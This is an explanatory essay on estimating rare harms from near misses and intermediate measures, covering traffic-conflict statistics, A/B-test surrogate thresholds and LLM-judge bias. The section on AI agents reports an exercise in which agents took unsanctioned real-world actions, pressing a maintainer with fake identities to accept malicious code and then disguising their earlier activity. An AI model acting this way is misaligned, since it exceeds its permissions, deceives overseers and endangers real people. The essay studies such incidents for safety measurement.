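Extreme value theory is a branch of statistics for estimating the probability of events more extreme than any in the data. Hydrologists can use it to estimate, from a much shorter record, the height of a flood that happens once in 200 years. Road researchers use it to estimate how often crashes happen from near misses, also called traffic conflicts. *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* (2026) describes the usual method, which treats a crash as a conflict in which the time to collision reached zero.

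A researcher first chooses a threshold u, such as 1.5 seconds, and keeps only the encounters below it. The next step is to fit a curve, the generalised Pareto distribution, to how far these encounters fall below the threshold:

P(time to collision ≤ t) = [1 + ξ(u − t) ÷ σ]^(−1/ξ)

The scale σ describes how quickly closer encounters become rarer, and the shape ξ describes whether that decline slows or speeds up near the extreme. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−(u − t)/σ). Setting t to zero gives the probability that a conflict ends in a crash, and multiplying that probability by the number of conflicts gives the expected number of crashes.

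The answer is sensitive to the shape. Suppose, for example, that a junction has 1,000 conflicts a year below 1.5 seconds and σ is 0.2 seconds.

| Shape ξ | Conflicts of 0.9 seconds or less in a year | Crashes predicted in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| −0.05 | 39 | 0.8 |
| 0 | 50 | 5.5 |
| 0.05 | 61 | 17 |

A year of data could easily fit all three curves, because the count of close conflicts would vary by about seven from year to year by chance. But the numbers of crashes the curves predict differ by a factor of 20. More data would narrow the range, though the researcher would still be relying on the curve where there are no observations.

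The method also assumes that crashes are extreme cases of the same process that produces near misses. This is plausible for a driver who misjudges a gap, since a slightly worse misjudgement would cause a crash, but less plausible for a driver who has fallen asleep. Such a driver may never appear among the near misses, which come mostly from people who were awake and braked in time. *A Unified Probabilistic Approach to Traffic Conflict Detection* (2024) treats conflicts and collisions as extremes of ordinary interactions, but warns that the probability of a conflict is not the probability of a collision.

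The approach is still attractive for evaluating interventions because it doesn't require waiting years for enough collisions. In *Using Extreme Value Theory to Evaluate the Leading Pedestrian Interval*, Hewett, Fawcett and colleagues (2023) studied traffic lights that let pedestrians start crossing before vehicles may turn. They used post-encroachment time, the time between one road user leaving a spot and another reaching it. They collected these times before and after the change, at treated and control junctions.

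The control junctions help to separate the effect of the lights from other changes in traffic, but checking the extrapolation to crashes would require comparing the predictions with later collision counts. The extrapolation calls for caution because even forecasting serious injury crashes from all injury crashes gave a result 3.4 times too high in Waymo's data, and near misses are further from serious injury than minor crashes are.

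### Near misses by AI agents

AI agents have now had near misses too. In August 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published its *Incident Report* on a computer-security exercise. Seven models attempted a hacking challenge on simulated networks in 122 runs. In ten of these runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the real internet, directed at real people and organisations.

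In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It used several invented identities to press the maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no real-world harm from these cases, but said that in several of them the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

The count could predict how often the same models would take unsanctioned actions in a similar test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took them in 9 of its 43 runs, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35, and the other five models in none of 44. The overall rate was 8%, but a 95% interval of roughly 4% to 15% would apply only if the runs were independent, and they were not, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. AISI says the 19 actions came mainly from one sustained line of activity, so they provide much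 less information than 19 separate incidents would.

To predict severe harm, we would need two more numbers:

expected severe harms = number of runs × share with unsanctioned actions × share of those that cause severe harm

The last share is zero out of ten in AISI's exercise. With so few cases, and again assuming independence, the 95% upper limit is 26%. Combined with the 8% rate, this means a million runs could produce anywhere from zero to about 21,000 severe harms, a range too wide to help decide how much protection to install.

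More runs of the same test wouldn't be enough to solve this, because ordinary use is so different from the test. AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' security filters, and some of the instructions wrongly implied that the task had no permitted solution. AISI can't yet say when the agents understood that they were acting in the real world, or how likely the behaviour is elsewhere.

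Ordinary use also lacks a reliable count of exposure, which can be hard to get even for self-driving cars. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* calculates 1.67 incidents per million autonomous miles, but it counts incidents from several jurisdictions and miles only from California. An equivalent rate for agents would require a count of the tasks they carry out with internet access and a consistent definition of an unsanctioned action.

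Extreme value theory can't make up for the missing data, because agents have no equivalent of time to collision. An agent can also respond to failure and may keep trying until something works, whereas a near miss on the road usually ends when the cars separate. When someone publicly challenged the malicious code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new identity.

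An intervention could easily reduce the count without reducing the danger. AISI is tightening internet access in its tests, which is a sensible precaution and should prevent many such actions there, but it would not change how a model behaves once released to the public. The count can measure a change in the model only if the test conditions stay the same before and after that change.

Researchers could begin to estimate how often near misses lead to harm by recording which safeguards stood between each action and the harm, and measuring how often each safeguard fails. In the most serious case, the main safeguard was a single human reviewer. With the consent of software projects, researchers could submit harmless code that resembles an attack and measure how often reviewers approve it. If reviewers approved 5% of these submissions, an agent making 20 independent attempts would have about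 a 64% chance of getting at least one through. The estimate would cover only this route to harm, and researchers would still need to find out how much damage approved code causes.

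## How to validate an intermediate measure and decide with it

Severe harms by AI agents are too rare for us to measure how well near misses predict them. Companies often have better evidence for ordinary outcomes, because they change their AI products frequently and test many of the changes in live experiments (A/B tests). Schultzberg shows how to use the results of past experiments to set a rule for releasing some changes based on an intermediate measure alone. The worked example is a customer-support agent that uses a language model, with numbers assumed for illustration. The same steps would apply to a safety filter if the harm it targets is common enough to count.

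### 1. Name the final outcome and the decision

In the example, the final outcome is whether the agent resolves a customer's problem without handing it to a person and without the customer getting in touch again within seven days. The intermediate measure is the share of the agent's replies to sample tickets that an LLM judge marks as correct under company policy. For each change to the agent, the company can ship it, drop it or run an A/B test. The company accepts at most a 10% risk that a change it ships without an A/B test fails to improve the resolution rate.

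The outcome has to cover everyone the change affects. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026), which describes support agents at the bank Nubank, notes that a team can usually raise satisfaction by transferring hard cases and frustrated customers to human staff. Measuring the outcome only for customers who stayed with the AI agent would reward the team for these transfers.

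### 2. Define the class of changes in advance

A rule learned from past changes works for a new change only if the measure relates to the outcome in the same way for both. Pooling prompt changes with model replacements can create a correlation that exists in neither group, as the earlier example with an R² of 0.81 showed. In a less extreme case that Schultzberg also simulated, the measure explained 72% of the variation in outcomes among prompt changes, 2% among model replacements and 27% in the pooled records. A rule fitted to the pooled records with a 5% risk limit shipped about a tenth of the model replacements, and 10.6% of those failed to help. A rule fitted to model replacements alone required a gain of 13.5 points on the measure and sent every model replacement to an A/B test.

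Nubank's results suggest that the relationship between an intermediate measure and the real outcome can differ even between similar products. For an agent that helps customers with overdue debt, failures on the offline tests fell by 3.5 percentage points and customer satisfaction rose by 40 points. For an agent that answers questions about credit limits, two kinds of failure fell by 15 and 11 points, but satisfaction rose by only 4.5. Each agent had its own tests, so the failure rates are not strictly comparable. Still, a team that used the first agent's results to forecast the second agent's gain in satisfaction would have predicted far too large a gain.

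The company should define its classes before it looks at the results, because trying enough groupings will turn up one in which the measure looks good by chance. It can then check whether the relationship is similar across subgroups, and whether the rule predicts the results of changes that were left out of the fitting. These checks can miss a hidden group of changes in which the measure is only weakly linked to the outcome. In one simulation, such a group made up a fifth of the changes. The estimated R² was about right, but 26% of the shipped changes failed to help, well above the 10% limit.

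### 3. Collect paired effects

For each past change, the company needs an estimate of its effect on the measure and its effect on the outcome. The example assumes 200 such pairs. The company should estimate the two effects from separate data, for instance by running the offline test on stored tickets and the A/B test on live customers. If it scores the same conversations that supply the outcome, the two estimates share chance errors that exaggerate the relationship, as can happen in other online experiments. When the correlation between the errors is 0.3, a true R² of 0.6 appears as 0.86. When the correlation is 0.5, the same R² appears as 0.98, and 11.6% of shipped changes fail to help.

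Another problem is that the measure can look better than it is if the company ran A/B tests only on changes that had already passed an offline check. The usual correction for noise can then remove more variation than the records contain, so that a true R² of 0.6 appears as a perfect 1. This can happen even though the tested changes have a narrower range of scores, which one might expect to make the measure look weaker. The company can fix the estimate if it knows exactly what the check was, but it would be simpler to also run A/B tests on a few of the changes that fail the check.

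A real example of paired effects comes from Nubank, where Gupta and colleagues compared successive versions of an agent that answers questions about card deliveries with the original. The two best versions reduced the average failure rate on offline tests by about 20 to 25 points and raised satisfaction by about 37 points. A version with almost no offline improvement had almost no effect on satisfaction. This is encouraging evidence that offline tests can predict what customers experience. But the comparison covered only about ten versions of one agent, and some of the differences were very large because the original lacked even the tools to act on a request. The team had also used the offline tests to exclude unpromising versions, so nobody knows how satisfied customers would have been with those.

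### 4. Correct for noise

Both effects in each pair are estimates, and their errors hide part of the relationship. In the example, the true effects on the measure have a variance of 4 across changes, and the error in each estimate has a variance of 1. For the outcome, both variances are 0.09. The share of the observed variation that is real is therefore

measure: 4 ÷ (4 + 1) = 0.8

outcome: 0.09 ÷ (0.09 + 0.09) = 0.5

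The apparent R² is the true value multiplied by both shares, or 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.24. A team that treated 0.24 as the true R² might abandon a measure that explains 60% of the variation in outcomes.

The company corrects the estimate by subtracting the known error variances from the observed variances, which brings 5 back to 4 and 0.18 back to 0.09. The covariance needs no correction if the errors are independent. In simulations with 200 changes, a true R² of 0.5 and as much noise as real variation, the uncorrected estimate was too low by 0.37 on average. The corrected estimate was too high by 0.03 on average, though it was typically off by about 0.17 in any single set of records.

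A correction that improves the estimate for one measure can still make it harder to choose between measures. Provenzano (2026), in *The Noise Is the Signal*, studied 69 candidate measures across 262 experiments at the online retailer Zalando. Each experiment estimated the effects on the measure and the outcome from the same customers, so a full correction also had to subtract the error the two estimates shared. But measures with more shared error also tended to be better predictors, because both properties partly reflect how closely the measure and the outcome are related among customers. Subtracting the shared error therefore made the estimates for good and bad candidates more similar, while the noise from having few experiments remained. In simulations based on these data, uncorrected estimates ranked two candidates correctly 82% of the time, compared with 64% for the most aggressive correction.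 A mild correction for noise in the measure alone did best, at 85%. A company can therefore choose a measure with little or no correction, but it still needs the corrected size of the relationship to set a threshold.

### 5. Check the judge separately in each arm

If an LLM judge is equally accurate on the old and new agents, its errors only change the scale of the measured difference between them. For example, if it passes 90% of good replies and fails 95% of bad ones, measured differences are 0.90 + 0.95 − 1 = 0.85 times the true ones, so a true gain of 2.0 points appears as 1.7. This is harmless if the factor is the same for every change.

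Now suppose the judge is slightly less accurate on the new agent's writing style, so it passes only 87% of the agent's good replies.

| | Old agent | New agent |
|---|---|---|
| Replies that are really good | 63% | 65% |
| Good replies that the judge passes | 90% | 87% |
| Bad replies that the judge passes by mistake | 5% | 5% |
| Expected pass rate | 58.55% | 58.30% |

The judge records the true gain of 2.0 points as a loss of 0.25 points. Its lower sensitivity takes 0.03 × 65% = 1.95 points off the new agent's score, which is more than the 1.7-point gain it would otherwise have recorded.

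Testing on more tickets doesn't help, because it makes the estimates cluster more tightly around the wrong value. Suppose the true gain is 1.6 points, from 60% to 61.6%. With 1,000 tickets per arm, the judge's scores show a loss 58% of the time. With 100,000 per arm, that rises to about 99%, because random error is rarely large enough to make the result come out right.

As with attack success rates, the company therefore needs human labels from both arms. If it knows only that the judge's accuracy differs by at most three points between the arms, then a measured loss of 0.25 is compatible with any true effect between

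(−0.25 − 3) ÷ 0.85 = −3.8 and (−0.25 + 3) ÷ 0.85 = 3.2

This range is too wide to tell whether the change helped.

The choice of scorer can substantially change the measured effect of an intervention. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, Crayton (2026) asked six models about films, cities and scientists that don't exist, then followed up with either a neutral prompt or one expressing confidence in the model's knowledge. The automatic scorer had an overall F1 of 0.916. Based on its scores for 300 matched cases, the confident prompt increased unsupported claims by 9.3 points. Based on a separate rater's scores, the increase was 2.3 points, with an interval that included zero. That rater was also a language model, so the experiment doesn't establish which result was right, but a researcher who checked only overall accuracy would have missed the disagreement.

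Correcting the result with estimated error rates takes many labels. For another pair of prompts, Crayton had 48 labelled answers per arm, and the corrected difference was 3.2 points with an interval from −14.6 to 19.7. Labelling the same cases in both arms gave a much more precise estimate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) provides a method for calculating such intervals, and an evaluator who reports a corrected score should include one. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) describes an automatic method for finding groups of cases that a judge scores unfairly and correcting their scores, but it can miss biases that its representation of the cases doesn't capture.

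### 6. Set a threshold

The company's threshold for shipping is the surrogate threshold effect at its chosen risk. To find it, the company first predicts the effect on the outcome from a measured effect x:

predicted effect = μ_Y + (C ÷ A) × (x − μ_S)

Here μ_S and μ_Y are the average effects on the measure and the outcome, C is the covariance between the true effects, and A is the variance of the measured effects, including the error in the new test. The true effect on the outcome varies around this prediction with variance

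v = Var(Y) − C² ÷ A

where Var(Y) is the variance of the true effects on the outcome. If the effects follow a normal distribution, the risk of no benefit is exactly 10% when the prediction is 1.28 standard deviations above zero. Solving for x gives the threshold:

s* = μ_S + (1.28√v − μ_Y) × A ÷ C

In the example, μ_S is 0.5, μ_Y is 0.05, A is 5, C is 0.465 and √v is 0.216, so

s* = 0.5 + (0.277 − 0.05) × 10.76 = 2.94

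Replacing 1.28 with −1.28 gives the lower threshold, −3.02. The company ships changes that score at least 2.94 points better than the current agent, drops those that score at least 3.02 points worse, and runs A/B tests on the rest. This settles about 20% of changes without an A/B test, 14% by shipping them and 6% by dropping them. About 5% of all shipped changes fail to help, which is below the maximum risk for a single change because most score above the threshold.

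The threshold depends heavily on the quality of the measure.

| Version of the example | Gain needed to ship |
|---|---|
| As above (R² of 0.6, standard error of 1 point) | 2.94 |
| Standard error of 0.5 points | 2.36 |
| Standard error of 2 points | 5.18 |
| R² of 0.9 | 1.85 |
| R² of 0.3 | 4.84 |

A real company has to estimate these quantities, and its estimates may be wrong. In simulations with a 5% limit, the rule exceeded the limit for 20% of companies with 100 past changes and 6% of those with 400. A company with few records should therefore aim for a lower risk than it can accept.

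Another weakness of the rule for safety decisions is that it limits how often a change fails to help, but not how much damage a failure does. A change that lowers resolution by 0.01 points counts the same as one that lowers it by 5 points. A safety team should also set a limit on the risk of a large loss, although the assumption of normally distributed effects is least trustworthy for large losses.

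### The Upworthy headlines

Schultzberg tried the full procedure on the Upworthy Research Archive, a public collection of experiments in which a media site showed readers different headlines for the same article. He excluded tests with faulty randomisation or too few views, which left 183 headline changes. An LLM judge scored each headline from 0 to 100, and the outcome was how often readers clicked.

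Both effects were measured quite precisely, with real differences accounting for 93% of the variation in the judge's scores and 74% of the variation in clicks. Yet the corrected R² was only 0.023, so differences in the judge's scores explained about 2% of the variation in the effects on clicks. The scores had to differ by 134 points to choose a headline without an A/B test, but the largest possible difference was 100. Under the rule, every headline therefore needed an A/B test, as it should when a measure has no demonstrated value.

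The poor result is not very surprising, because the judge rated how clearly readers could tell from a headline what they would get, and leaving that unclear can attract clicks. A judge with different instructions might have done better, so the result doesn't show that LLM judges can't predict clicks. The measure might also work for some types of headline, but each of the ten types had only 9 to 27 examples. The result shows that a precise measure can be almost useless for a decision, and that the company would learn this only by comparing the measure with the outcome.

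### 7. Keep auditing

Once the company starts using the rule, it runs A/B tests only on changes that score between −3.02 and 2.94, so it no longer sees how the highest-scoring changes affect customers. If its developers learn to write replies that get high scores from the judge but don't solve problems, this will affect the highest-scoring changes most, and the results of the remaining A/B tests may look almost the same as before.

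Schultzberg simulated this with 150 proposed changes in each period. From the seventh period on, very large gains on the measure no longer brought larger gains in resolution. About 19 changes per period still shipped under the rule, and 31% of them (about six) did not help. A statistical monitor on the ordinary A/B tests detected the problem in only 1.7% of simulations.

The remedy is to run A/B tests on a random sample of the changes that the rule would ship. The sample must be random because otherwise the audited changes may not be typical of the ones the company ships. When the company audited 40% of these changes, it detected the problem in 96% of simulations, typically after three and a half periods, and the number of harmful releases after the relationship broke down fell from 59 to 23. The audit doesn't have to delay a release, since the company can give the change to most customers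 and keep a small random group on the old version.

Nubank already tries new versions on 1% to 5% of its traffic first, so it could technically run such audits. Auditing a safeguard is harder to justify because the comparison group goes without it. A developer could instead compare two versions of the safeguard, which would show whether improvements on the measure still reduce harm.

### When nobody can count the harm

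The procedure requires paired effects, and nobody has them for completed attacks. Matching the outcome in a single case where both effects are known is no evidence that a measure will work again. Margueritte and colleagues show that, under mild assumptions, any single measure the intervention affects can be multiplied by some number to match one average effect on the outcome. Developers can sometimes use a low benchmark score to rule out a danger without paired effects, but they need another approach to estimate how much a filter reduces harm.

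The developer could test each link between the filter and the harm separately. It might use red-teaming to measure how many dangerous answers the filter blocks, and an uplift trial to measure how much such answers help people. This can reveal a broken link, such as answers that help nobody. But multiplying the average results can give the wrong total. Suppose half of the people asking are hobbyists and half are serious attackers. The filter blocks 80% of the dangerous answers to hobbyists and none of those to attackers, so it blocks 40% on average. A dangerous answer raises the chance of an attack by 2 percentage points among attackers and not at all among hobbyists, or by 1 point on average. Multiplying the averages (40% × 1%) gives four attacks prevented per 1,000 people, but the filter prevents none. The developer needs results for the same groups at every link, and even then would miss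 any effect the filter has through other routes.

For links it can't test, the developer can calculate how bad they would have to be to change the decision. Let q be the share of blocked users who switch to another tool, and r their risk of doing harm with that tool, divided by their risk with the chatbot's answer. If those who don't switch do no harm, then among the blocked users

share of harm prevented = 1 − q × r

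Suppose experts place q between 30% and 90% and r between 0.5 and 1.5. The filter's effect could then range from preventing 85% of the harm to increasing it by 35%. The developer can narrow the range for r by testing the other tools. If they are no more dangerous than the chatbot, r is at most 1, and the filter would prevent at least 10% of the harm. Narrowing q to between 50% and 70% would not settle whether the filter helps, because harm could still rise by 5%.

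The ranges must be wide enough to include the truth, and people easily make them too narrow. *RAW* (2026), which estimates the effects of refusals by deployed chatbots, calculates how much mislabelling would reverse each of its results. In one of its 19 sets of conversations, a second classifier rejected 82% of the first judge's refusal labels. A developer who had allowed for 10% or 20% disagreement would have been far too confident.

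Using several measures helps if they fail for different reasons. Suppose each of three measures has a 20% chance of wrongly showing a benefit. If their errors are independent, all three are wrong 0.8% of the time. But if half of each measure's errors come from a shared cause, such as a model that recognises every test, all three are wrong about 10% of the time. Adding more measures with the same weakness would barely reduce this. A developer would learn more by combining a red-team score with a measure such as attempts to buy a controlled chemical, which also covers people who use other tools.

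A new measure may also add nothing to what the developer already knows. In *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 1,255 attempts by coding agents to write tests for software bugs. They already knew whether each test ran and what it had cost to produce, and they checked whether an LLM judge's rating of the agent's work helped predict if the test would correctly recognise the real fix. Ratings from four smaller judges gave no detectable improvement. Ratings from a larger judge raised the AUC, the chance of ranking a successful attempt above an unsuccessful one, by 0.050, but simple counts of the agent's actions, such as how many files it read, accounted for most of this improvement. Yan and colleagues could measure this because they knew which tests worked. When a harm can't be observed, a developer can only judge whether a measure adds anything by looking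 at how each measure works.

Finally, the developer can rely on a measure provisionally and commit to a follow-up, as drug companies do under accelerated approval. A gradual release is a weak follow-up for very rare harms. If a service has a billion users, a 1% release reaches 10 million people. For a harm that affects 1 in 100 million, the developer would expect 0.1 cases, and would probably see none even if the release had doubled the risk. Incident reports don't solve the problem, because the incidents that people report are not a random sample, and the method that Ji and colleagues use to correct forecasts with a small set of known outcomes requires those cases to resemble the rest. A useful follow-up would therefore study more common events, such as blocked users switching to other tools, and set in advance a date and a result that would end reliance on the measure.

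Bounding is the best of these approaches to try first, because it takes little work and shows which link most needs testing. Testing that link can narrow the range, and a second measure can check for routes that the chain leaves out. Provisional reliance produces no evidence unless the follow-up happens, so it can't replace the other approaches.

### Acting on an unvalidated measure

The support company can demand 90% confidence before it ships a change because it can run an A/B test on anything that falls short. A developer facing an unobservable harm can't run that test and must still decide whether to install the filter. If gains and losses of the same size matter equally and a change costs nothing, the best choice is to make any change whose predicted effect is positive. In the support-agent example, this lowers the threshold from 2.94 points to −0.04. Requiring strong validation when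 nobody can provide it therefore amounts to choosing to leave people unprotected. This argument is most persuasive for a cheap, easily removed filter that blocks a plausible route to an irreversible harm, because outcome data would arrive only after attacks had happened.

Opponents can reply that the threshold of −0.04 still comes from 200 past changes with known outcomes. Without such data, even the belief that a better score means less harm is an assumption. Doctors made the same assumption about flecainide and learned it was wrong only because a trial counted deaths. If a harm can't be observed, no such trial can expose the mistake, and developers may spend years improving a score that has nothing to do with safety.

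Relying on a measure can also lead a developer to take other risks. Suppose a developer concludes from its filter's score that the filter prevents 90% of misuse, and therefore releases a model that would cause three times as much harm as the old one if neither had a filter. It expects harm to fall to 3 × 10% = 30% of the old model's unfiltered level. If the filter prevents only half of the misuse, harm rises to 150% of that level, even though the filter works to some extent.

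A developer that would release the model anyway, and is only deciding whether to add the filter, should usually add it unless the plausible range for the filter's effect includes a serious increase in harm. But if the developer would use the filter's score to justify releasing a more dangerous model or removing another protection, it should base the decision on the least favourable value in that range. In the last example, if that value is 50%, the developer should not release the new model.
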